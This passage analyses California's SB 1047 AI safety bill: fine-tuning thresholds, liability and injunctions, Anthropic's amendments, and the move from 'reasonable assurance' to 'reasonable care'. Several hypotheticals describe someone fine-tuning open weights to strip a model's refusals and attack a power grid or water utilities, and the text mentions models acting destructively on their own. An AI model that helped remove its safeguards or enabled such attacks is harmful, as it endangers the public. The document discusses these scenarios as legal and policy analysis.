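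In August Wiener amended the bill so that a person who fine-tuned a model counted as a developer only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, a minimum no state agency could alter. The person also had to do the full $10 million of fine-tuning themselves, which protected businesses that built on a downloaded model without knowing how much work others had already done on it. Few university laboratories could spend $10 million on computing power for one project, so the minimum also answered most of the concern about academics.

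A higher threshold freed more people who fine-tune models from the bill's duties, but it could leave companies that release weights responsible for more of the resulting models. If that led Meta to stop publishing its largest models, small companies that build on free models would suffer, even though the state could never sue them under the bill. This indirect harm was a more plausible danger to startups than liability of their own, but it would have depended on how cautiously Meta's lawyers read the bill.

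### A released model, a $1 million fine-tune and an attack

Suppose a company trains a covered model and publishes its weights. A stranger downloads them, spends $1 million on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals and improve its hacking ability, and then uses the model to attack California's power grid. The attack causes $600 million in damage.

Under the enrolled bill, only the company is a developer. The stranger spent a tenth of the minimum for creating a new covered model, so the bill imposes no safety duties on them. The stranger has still committed serious crimes and owes damages under ordinary law, but the victims are unlikely to collect much.

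The attack does not make the company liable by itself. The Attorney General has to prove that the company broke one of its duties and, to win a civil penalty, that this violation caused the damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The result would depend heavily on what the company did before release:

- **It never tested what fine-tuning could do.** This is a clear violation, because the bill required tests that took later modifications into account. The state would still have to show that proper testing would have led the company to withhold the model or protect it better.
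- **It found that cheap fine-tuning made the model dangerous, and released it anyway.** The company is in serious trouble, because the bill prohibited a release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- **It tried similar fine-tuning with a realistic budget and found nothing alarming.** The company has a good defense, even though its tests turned out to be wrong.
- **An equally capable model was already free to download.** The company can argue that the stranger would simply have used that one, so its own release did not materially enable the attack.

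The drafting error in the definition of a derivative complicates the first two cases. Read literally, the definition leaves out any copy whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less. The company would argue that it had no duty to prevent harm from such a copy, because it was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legal blog Inside Global Tech also described $10 million as a minimum, but it treated 3 × 10^25 operations as a minimum too, when the text made it a maximum.

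The state could answer that the stranger started with an unmodified copy, which was a derivative, and that the attack would have been much harder without it. If the stranger connected the model to hacking tools, the result might also qualify as a copy "combined with other software". The bill's testing rules also referred to "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. A company could therefore hardly claim that the bill let it ignore cheap modifications when it designed its tests.

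What a careful company would have done is much less certain. If someone can strip every known safeguard from open weights for $1 million, a court might decide that reasonable care required the company to keep the weights private. Or it might accept the best available protection as enough, especially if other developers released similar models. The company could also argue that the stranger's crime was the true cause of the damage, but that argument would be difficult under a law whose main purpose was to make developers guard against such crimes.

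### The threat of jail

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, as Wiener replied, because the bill's only criminal penalty was for perjury, which does not cover honest mistakes or wrong predictions.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument in August. It accepted that perjury has to be willful, but pointed out that executives would be swearing to judgments about the nature and magnitude of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and about the risk that their own safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm expected lawyers to protect executives by listing every imaginable danger, which would make the certifications less useful to the state. It cited research on financial disclosures, which found that analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too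 much.

The danger of prison was small because a prosecutor would have found it hard to prove that an executive had lied about an uncertain risk. The prediction about defensive paperwork was more convincing, and removing the perjury clause would not have entirely prevented such paperwork, since companies can also fear civil suits. Wiener dropped the clause in August and replaced the certification with an unsworn "statement of compliance", so the final bill created no new crime. Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply. An executive who deliberately deceived the state could therefore still have faced prosecution.

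### Whether Congress should decide

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, after he had announced the last major amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken that effort. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and make it harder to compete with China. OpenAI thought states should deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

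Business groups agreed. The *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent the next day, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

OpenAI did not object to the standard of care or the size of the penalties, and its argument would have applied to almost any state law on catastrophic risk. Its point about expertise was serious, because some knowledge of weapons is classified and a state Attorney General's office employs few people who could judge a test for dangerous biological capabilities. The bill reduced this problem by letting developers design their own tests and not requiring state approval before a release. But an official who sued over a badly designed test would still have needed experts to explain what was wrong with it.

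The federal alternatives to SB 1047 were weak. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments and several bills in Congress. The three bills it had endorsed would have given the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis, widened access to AI research tools and supported AI education. None would have made a developer liable for a catastrophe. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

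SB 1047 left room for Congress to take over. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, and its safety rules did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. Wiener wrote in May that he would be very happy to see binding federal legislation, which would most likely displace his bill. After the veto, he was still defending state action in February 2026, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

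Some opponents, including members of Congress in August, objected that the bill tied companies to federal guidance that did not exist. The bill's defenders replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. They were right about the final text, which required developers only to "consider" such guidance. The complaint would have been fairer in April, when the bill required many developers to implement such guidance. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused both the members of Congress and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, another opponent, of making false claims about the bill.

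OpenAI and the investors also predicted that companies would leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business that offered its services to Californians. He had also told Y Combinator that it covered every developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz correctly objected that the text contained no such condition. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention California, whereas the state's privacy law, which Wiener gave as his model, makes doing business there an explicit condition.

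The firm then argued both that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce and that developers could avoid it by leaving California, which are hard to reconcile. A court would probably have required some connection with California, such as releasing a model to people there. Under that rule, a company could not have avoided the bill by moving its headquarters, but the bill should have stated the rule.

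### The complaint that the bill was too weak

Other critics thought Wiener had conceded too much. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, complained in August that he had loosened the bill's liability provisions, partly at the request of the AI company Anthropic. The group overstated the change in its summary, claiming that the Attorney General could now seek only an injunction, and only after a catastrophe. The enrolled bill also allowed suits for damages and penalties, and it did not require a catastrophe before an injunction.

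The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework", and asked for audits by the state or by independent firms. The bill's April draft left outside audits to the developer's judgment, but the final version made them compulsory.

The bill covered only very large models, which drew criticism from both directions. CalChamber's coalition argued that a small model built for a harmful purpose could be more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. That was a reason to doubt how much protection the bill offered, but the coalition did not ask Wiener to extend the same duties to small developers.

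Wiener's first proposal, SB 294, sounded more ambitious on liability than SB 1047. He introduced it in 2023 as an outline to start discussion, and his office announced that the bill would establish "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks". SB 1047 gave victims no new right to sue, and a developer that had taken reasonable care could avoid liability for a disaster.

Automatic liability would have made the power grid case much simpler, because the company would have had to pay if its model had materially enabled the attack, however good its tests were. Victims would have had a better chance of compensation, and developers a stronger reason to look for risks that their competitors had missed. But it would also have justified the fears of open-weight developers far more than SB 1047 did, because no amount of care before release would have protected them. The blogger Zvi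 Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted its limits and called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" in *Guide to SB 1047*.

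## August 2024: the end of penalties before harm

Under the draft of 3 July 2024, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty from a developer for a violation that had harmed no one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to change that. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a long list of amendments. The committee approved the bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Versions containing many of those amendments followed on 19 and 22 August.

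### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic shared Wiener's main worry. It thought future models could well help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or act destructively on their own, and that private companies had too little incentive to prevent this. It also liked the idea of a safety and security protocol, which resembled the plans it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such plans.

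Anthropic objected that the state would judge the content of developers' safety plans before anything had gone wrong. The July draft required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and the state could seek large penalties if they fell short. Anthropic thought this approach might suit a mature industry, but AI companies were still learning which precautions worked. It said its own leaders had spent months writing a Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger precautions as models become more dangerous, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong precautions.

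Anthropic therefore proposed that anyone who spent more than $100 million training a model should have to publish a protocol but be free to decide its contents. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, had made materially false statements about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had used the model. Anthropic expected this liability to make companies use their knowledge of their own systems, which regulators lacked, to find precautions that worked.

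This plan needed a reason to hold a developer responsible for somebody else's attack. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist uses one of its machines to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This was a large concession, since Anthropic would have owed that duty itself. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued in the spring that liability should rest with the user.

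Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It already had a protocol, so a duty to publish one would have been less of a burden for it than for competitors without one, and it stood to gain from lighter enforcement. Its evidence still deserved some weight, because few other organizations had tried to put such a protocol into practice.

### Which requests the legislature accepted

Wiener said on 15 August that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for but addressed its core concerns, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The enrolled bill did leave out some of Anthropic's requests, but it only partly addressed the company's core concerns.

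| Anthropic's request | Result in the enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Allow enforcement before harm only over missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly accepted: limits on penalties, but injunctions available for any violation |
| Make the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it took reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency took over three of its tasks |
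| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Accepted |
| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices | Accepted |
| Expect less precision about tests before training starts | Mostly accepted: detailed test records due before release instead |
| Count fine-tuning as creating a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly accepted: $10 million only |
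| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Mostly refused, with some relief for contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused: still 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude authorized military and intelligence operations | Refused, but with a new exception for conflicting federal contracts |

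Anthropic had hoped that a narrower bill would attract wider support, but many opponents did not change their position. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were more about "optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. The Senate, which had passed the bill 32–1 in May, accepted the Assembly's version 30–9.

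### The July and enrolled clauses compared

In July, the bill required harm or imminent danger for an injunction but not for a penalty. After the August amendments, the enrolled bill required harm or imminent danger for most penalties on developers, but not for injunctions.

| | 3 July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty for breaking the safety duties | Any violation from 2026 | Only a violation from 2026 that causes death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
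| Injunction | Only if the model has caused such harm or is an imminent risk or threat | No harm condition |
| Orders the text names | Modify, shut down or delete the model | None |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, and Labor Commissioner over employee protections | Attorney General |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Unsworn statement |
| Outside audits | From 2028, with nonbinding state guidance | From 2026, with binding state rules to follow |

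The amendments ended penalties before harm only for violations of a developer's safety duties, with an exception for imminent danger. The California Legislature kept such penalties for employers that retaliated against whistleblowers and for operators of computing clusters who skipped their customer checks, and added them for auditors who misrepresented their findings.

The enrolled bill also changed what had to have caused the harm, from the model in the July version to the violation itself. The state would have had to connect the harm to the broken rule, so a developer that reported an incident late could not have faced a penalty merely because its model had, for unrelated reasons, helped somebody damage property.

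As in July, the listed harms had no minimum size, so one injury could have been enough for a penalty. They also included theft, which could have covered theft of the model itself. If a developer had neglected the security measures the bill required and a foreign government had copied its model's weights, the state could have argued that the violation had caused a "theft or misappropriation of property" and sought a penalty before anyone used the copy in an attack.

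The bill did not define "imminent", which ordinarily means about to happen. A developer that skipped its tests on an unreleased model could probably have avoided a penalty because the danger was not imminent. That defense would probably have failed for a developer that released a model it knew could guide an attack on the power grid, although its lawyers could have argued that nobody was known to be planning such an attack.

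With no harm condition in the bill, judges would have applied California's general law on injunctions. Nathan Calvin wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this law allows an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten "irreparable injury", meaning injury that money cannot properly repair. He called this standard high but reachable. It may have been easier for the state to meet than for a private plaintiff, because California courts have sometimes presumed harm to the public when a government body seeks an injunction that a law specifically authorizes.

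The August amendments also removed the references to shutdown and deletion. Anthropic had called deletion extreme because it could destroy something that took enormous time and money to build. It proposed "full securing" instead, which meant deleting every copy except a few kept under strict security. The enrolled bill mentioned neither remedy. A judge could still have issued an injunction ordering a developer to take a dangerous model offline, since injunctions are meant to stop harmful activity. Deletion would have been harder to justify if secure storage protected the public equally well.

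### The end of the Frontier Model Division and of perjury

Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division because it thought the science had not produced settled practices for the office to enforce. It argued that the office would therefore have a broad and vague mandate, and that the office's opinions or political agenda could harm startups as well as large developers. Anthropic suggested that the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, take over only the power to raise the thresholds for covered models.

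The agency would also have issued safety guidance and written binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, grew from five members to nine. It would have had to approve the agency's rules and guidance before they took effect.

The July text also required the Division to advise the Attorney General on possible violations and to charge developers fees to cover its costs. The enrolled bill dropped both tasks without reassigning them. It sent incident reports and compliance statements, along with redacted protocols and audit reports, straight to the Attorney General, whose office would have had more to review with less expert help.

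Removing the penalty of perjury changed less in practice, because the risk of prosecution had always been small. A senior officer still had to sign a compliance document every year and within 30 days of a model's first release. The document's contents were almost the same, but one requirement was softer. The officer now had to give "an assessment of" the critical harms a model might cause, whereas under the July text the officer had to state their "nature and magnitude".

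### Whether the state had to wait for a catastrophe

Many accounts of the amendments said the state could now sue only after a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* said that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but that the state could ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* also tied the state's suits to a catastrophe.

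Advocates of stricter rules repeated the claim. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in *California SB 1047* that the state could sue only after a model had caused harm. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz that was worded almost identically to Silicon Republic's. The claim may have spread from the news site TechCrunch, which Consumer Watchdog cited when it described the amendments.

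The claim was wrong about when the state could sue. The versions that mentioned a catastrophe were also wrong about how much harm the state had to show. Before anyone was hurt, the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation and a penalty over one that posed an imminent danger. After an injury, the state could seek a penalty even if the damage was far below $500 million. The Los Angeles Times correctly described the penalties as available "in the event of imminent threat or harm".

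Anthropic read the bill the same way, although it had asked for narrower enforcement. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the Attorney General kept "broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief", even before any harm occurred. It considered this power much narrower than in the July version but still open to overreach.

The critics were right, however, that the change weakened enforcement. Under the July version, if the state learned that a developer had never written a protocol, it could have sought a penalty at once. Under the enrolled bill, it would usually have had to ask for an order, persuade a judge that the missing protocol threatened irreparable injury, and wait for the developer to comply. A developer that disobeyed the order would have been in contempt of court, but one that complied might have paid little more than the legal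 costs. Developers that expected to be caught late or never would therefore have had less reason to follow the rules from the start.

The enrolled bill was more lenient than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic's July proposal would have let the state act against a company that had no protocol or ignored its own, without waiting for harm. These violations are fairly easy to prove, and a court can rule on them without deciding which safety tests work. The enrolled bill allowed a penalty for them only if harm or imminent danger followed, as it did in disputes over the quality of a test.

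### Acting before or after harm

Anthropic's argument is strongest where a court would have to settle a scientific question. Suppose the state sued a developer for testing its model's knowledge of pathogens with written questions instead of laboratory trials. If nobody had been hurt, the case would depend on experts who disagreed about which method was better. Other companies would have good reason to copy the method the judge approved, even if researchers found a better one a year later. Anthropic described safety protocols as "wet clay" and feared that early rules would lock the industry into poor practices.

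Once harm has happened, a court has more evidence. It can examine how the attacker used the model, which safeguards failed and whether the developer had reason to expect the harm. The court no longer has to guess whether the danger was real, though the parties may still dispute the answers to these other questions.

Eleveld and Jaisimha compared this approach to holding an oil company responsible for careless drilling only after a disastrous spill. The comparison leaves out the injunctions that remained, but it fits a system that relies on penalties and damages after harm occurs. Marcus added that legal action could take many years and that companies might "roll the dice".

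Limited assets make the problem worse. Imagine a company worth $20 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than $20 billion, so its expected loss from liability is at most $20 million a year. Liability alone would not justify spending $100 million a year on precautions that removed the danger, although the public would gain five times that amount. Its executives might still spend the money out of conscience or fear for their reputations.

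The enrolled bill kept the rule on affiliated companies, which would have stopped a rich parent company from avoiding liability through a subsidiary with no assets, but would not have helped if the whole group lacked the money to pay. The bill did not require developers to carry insurance. In its August letter, Anthropic mentioned regulating insurance as another way to give companies an incentive, along with private regulators that would have their own reasons to prevent catastrophes.

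Deterrence also depends on what a company believes. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting honest skeptics decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but most of that peril would fall on other people. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at zero expects to pay nothing, so the threat of liability does not deter it, and such a company may be the one that most needs a rule.

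Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse could arrive in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established better practices. On that timeline, the first catastrophe could have come while the law still relied mainly on the threat of liability.

Moving toward liability after harm also brought the bill closer to existing California law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that the bill's liability provisions mostly clarified rules that probably applied to AI developers already. He saw considerable value in this because the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. Marcus still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, partly for this reason and partly because it protected whistleblowers.

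Other supporters saw less room to weaken the bill. A week before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Lawrence Lessig was a law professor, and the other three were prominent AI researchers. By that measure, any real weakening was a mistake, although the Los Angeles Times still listed Hinton among the bill's supporters after the changes.

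The case for waiting is persuasive when a penalty depends on a contested judgment about safety science. It is much weaker for plain failures such as publishing no protocol, because a modest penalty would have been easy to justify and a solvent company could have paid it. The power to seek injunctions partly made up for the lost penalties, but only if the Attorney General learned of a violation in time.

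### Anthropic's letter to Newsom

In a letter of 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but that Anthropic was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. On the same day, OpenAI wrote to Wiener that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Amodei agreed that federal action might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

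Anthropic considered honesty from developers a major benefit of the bill. Some companies had no safety protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and in its view nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plans or test results. Anthropic also welcomed that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, and thought companies of its own size could manage compliance.

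Anthropic's most detailed complaint was about audits. The Government Operations Agency would issue non-binding safety guidance for developers and binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with every safety duty, including the duty to take reasonable care. Developers could reject an auditor's recommendations. As Anthropic best understood it, this arrangement would not bring back unnecessary enforcement before harm, but it found the wording ambiguous and feared that badly run audits would neglect the main safety questions.

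The concern was reasonable. An auditor might have treated the agency's guidance as the test of reasonable care and reported a company that departed from it. The company would have had to publish that report, with limited redactions, and send it to the Attorney General, who could have used it to seek an injunction. Companies could therefore have found it hard to ignore guidance that was officially optional. But an audit was also one of the few ways the state could learn of a violation before anyone was hurt, and early discovery mattered more once most penalties before harm had been removed.

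The schedule would have added to the uncertainty, because audits were to begin in January 2026 but the agency had until January 2027 to issue its rules. The first auditors might have had to decide for themselves what counted as reasonable care. When Anthropic endorsed a later California bill in 2025, it still complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

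## From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The August 2024 amendments also changed the standard for judging a developer's precautions. Until then, a developer's safety protocol and tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm. The enrolled bill instead required the developer to take "reasonable care". A court would then have asked whether the developer had acted as a careful company would, rather than how much confidence its precautions justified. The two standards would lead to different results mainly when a developer does everything anyone could fairly expect and still cannot tell whether its model is safe.

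### What reasonable assurance meant

The phrase "reasonable assurance" was in the bill from the start. Under the California Legislature's text of 7 February, a developer could gain an exemption by making a positive safety determination. A developer that could not make one needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". The tests had a separate standard: they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By 5 June Wiener had extended the reasonable assurance standard to the tests and, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported, to the exemption.

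Later in June, the Assembly Privacy Committee changed the assurance to cover *unreasonable* risk instead of hazardous capabilities. This made the assurance easier to give, because it now allowed for some danger.

The California Legislature's 16 April text did not define reasonable assurance. The 5 June version included a definition, which stated that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", as the markup in the Legislature's committee analysis of 18 June shows. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two versions between those dates, so Wiener may have added the definition as early as 30 April.

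The definition of "reasonable assurance" limited how confident a developer had to be but set no minimum, so a court could have required anything from "probably safe" to "almost certainly safe". In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser, called the definition "open-ended" and asked the legislature to specify what it required.

Auditing is a likely source of the phrase "reasonable assurance," though the drafters did not credit it to any other field. An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, which professional standards describe as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Since 1977 federal law has also required listed companies to keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances" against unauthorized transactions. A safety protocol resembles these controls because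 both are written procedures that a company adopts to prevent a bad outcome. American nuclear regulators also use the phrase when deciding whether a reactor can operate without endangering the public. However, AI developers in 2024 had very few detailed standards to be measured against, while auditing and nuclear engineering had decades of them.

Under the bill's 3 July text, a court would have had to decide how large a risk was unreasonable, and then how confident the developer could justifiably be, based on its protocol and tests, that the real risk was smaller. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model has a dangerous ability at 10 percent, and the best available test detects the ability half the time and never gives a false positive. If the test doesn't detect the ability, the chance that the model has it falls only to about 5 percent. A court that thought 5 percent was too high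 could have found the protocol inadequate, even though no better test was available.

### The objection that nobody could give it

Many opponents described the reasonable assurance standard as stricter than it was. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, they often complained that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that nobody could meet such a test but pointed out that the bill expressly did not require certainty. It thought the misreading had probably helped get the standard removed.

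Mozilla objected that the bill required developers to certify outcomes that would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", and argued that even the developer of a word processor could not reasonably certify such outcomes. House Science Committee Democrats argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations a company would need were significantly underdeveloped.

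This is a serious difficulty, because tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because the testers wrote poor prompts, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. A later user may get it to succeed. Testers also cannot list every task that people will try with a general-purpose model.

But the difficulty does not show the standard was wrong. If a developer cannot become reasonably confident that its model poses no unreasonable risk of mass casualties, that is a good reason to delay the release. To meet the standard, the developer could have limited access to the model, watched for misuse and released it in stages, as well as testing its abilities. Developers of open-weight models would have found the standard hardest to meet, because they give up most of those options when they publish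 the weights.

### What reasonable care meant

Nathan Calvin explained the sponsors' reasons in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm. The new wording made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk, and used the most common standard in existing tort law. The sponsors therefore accepted part of the objection, although the old text had never required developers to foresee everything.

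Reasonable care, the ordinary test in a negligence case, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court considers what the defendant knew or could have found out, how likely and serious the harm was, and how burdensome the missing precaution would have been.

The change affected some duties more than others, because the July text already used the word "reasonable" for several of them.

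| Duty | 3 July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Gives reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Sets out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| Tests in the protocol | Specific tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that the risk is not unreasonable | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the risk is unreasonable |
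| Protection against theft and misuse | "Appropriate" protections | "Reasonable" and "appropriate" protections |
| Safeguards before release | Implement reasonable safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| Release | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one |

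The largest change was to the testing requirements. The July draft required the protocol to identify test results that would justify confidence in the model. The enrolled bill required only a careful procedure for finding out whether the model was dangerous. A good test with an uncertain result could have satisfied the enrolled bill but not the July draft.

Reasonable care is not always a lenient standard. Lawyers often explain it with a formula from the federal judge Learned Hand, under which a person must take a precaution if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

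*B* < *P* × *L*

*California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, applied the formula to AI. It put the loss from a global catastrophe at $100 trillion. With a 10 percent chance of that catastrophe, the formula would justify precautions costing up to $10 trillion. If the loss were infinite, a developer would have to take every precaution within its power.

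The calculation assumes that a single precaution would remove the whole risk. A precaution should be valued by how much it lowers the risk, so a test that cut the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a million would be worth $100 million. That is still a lot to spend on one test, and it shows how a court could demand much more from AI developers than from most businesses. But as AEI acknowledged, the first lawsuits would presumably concern smaller events. For a $500 million cyberattack, a precaution that cut the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent would be worth $5 million. Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic, and in a case about AI the probabilities would be largely guesswork.

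### The four factors

Section 22606(b) of the enrolled bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, and the way the developer carried it out, was worse than, similar to or better than what other companies with equally powerful models had done;
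- how thoroughly the developer had looked into the risks of critical harm, recorded and assessed them, and kept them under control.

All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so how a developer's protocol compared with its rivals' would not by itself have decided whether the developer won or lost.

The factors came from the optional model jury instructions in earlier drafts. In August Wiener moved shortened versions into the proposed law itself, so any court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to treat them as relevant.

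The third factor would have tied the standard to industry practice. If one company began testing whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and its main competitors followed, a developer that did not would soon have had an inferior protocol. Companies could have compared protocols because the enrolled bill required them to publish theirs. It also required them to consider "industry best practices" in meeting their duties, which the July text had not. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* later suggested that safety policies published under SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, could likewise help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care.

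The same factor could have lowered the standard. If competition led every company to cut its testing from three months to three weeks, each could still have truthfully said that its protocol was comparable to the others'. Only a handful of companies could afford a covered model, so decisions by a few of them could have shifted the norm. The comparison would have been least useful for the first company to reach a new level of ability, because no other company would have had a similarly powerful model.

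The words "not conclusive" gave courts a way to respond if standards declined across the industry. In a well-known negligence case from 1932, Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could have said the same of AI developers, but only with evidence that a better test existed and was affordable.

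The second factor could have encouraged companies to promise little, since a company that promised ambitious tests and skipped some would have looked worse on it than one that made modest promises and kept them. The first and third factors discouraged this, because a thin protocol would have counted against the company on both.

### A good test that misses a dangerous ability

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into a replica of a water utility's computer network. It runs one copy of the model at a time, as all its competitors do, and the model fails. The company releases it. Six months later, attackers use dozens of copies working together to break into real utilities' networks. They disable water treatment plants in several cities and cause $700 million of damage.

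Under the July standard, the state would have argued that tests on single copies justified no confidence about what groups of copies could do. It would have been a weak defense for the company to say that competitors used the same test, because a gap in testing is just as dangerous when every company has it. The company would have answered that reasonable assurance never meant certainty, and that the court should judge its evidence as it stood at the time of release. Either side could have won, but the state would not have needed to show that the company had behaved worse than its competitors.

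Under the enrolled bill, the state would have had to show that a careful developer would have tested groups of copies. The company's protocol was comparable to its competitors', so the third factor would have helped it. The fourth factor, the quality of the company's own investigation, would probably have decided the case. If researchers had published evidence months earlier that groups of models could break into systems that single models could not, the company's defense would have been weak. It would have been weaker still if an employee had proposed the test and a manager had refused to spend $200,000 on it. If nobody in the field had thought of the problem, the company would probably have won on this point.

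### The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk

The state could also have argued from Section 22603(c) of the enrolled bill, which still prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause does not mention care. Read literally, it applies to a model that was too dangerous, regardless of how hard the developer had tried to find out. The four factors applied only to reasonable care, so on that reading they would not have protected the company in the example.

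A court might have rejected such a strict reading. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what people know about it, and the sponsors had said they wanted the ordinary standard of tort law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is circular but suggests judging the risk as a sensible person would have at the time. If a court had agreed, a danger that nobody could have discovered would not have put a developer in breach of the ban.

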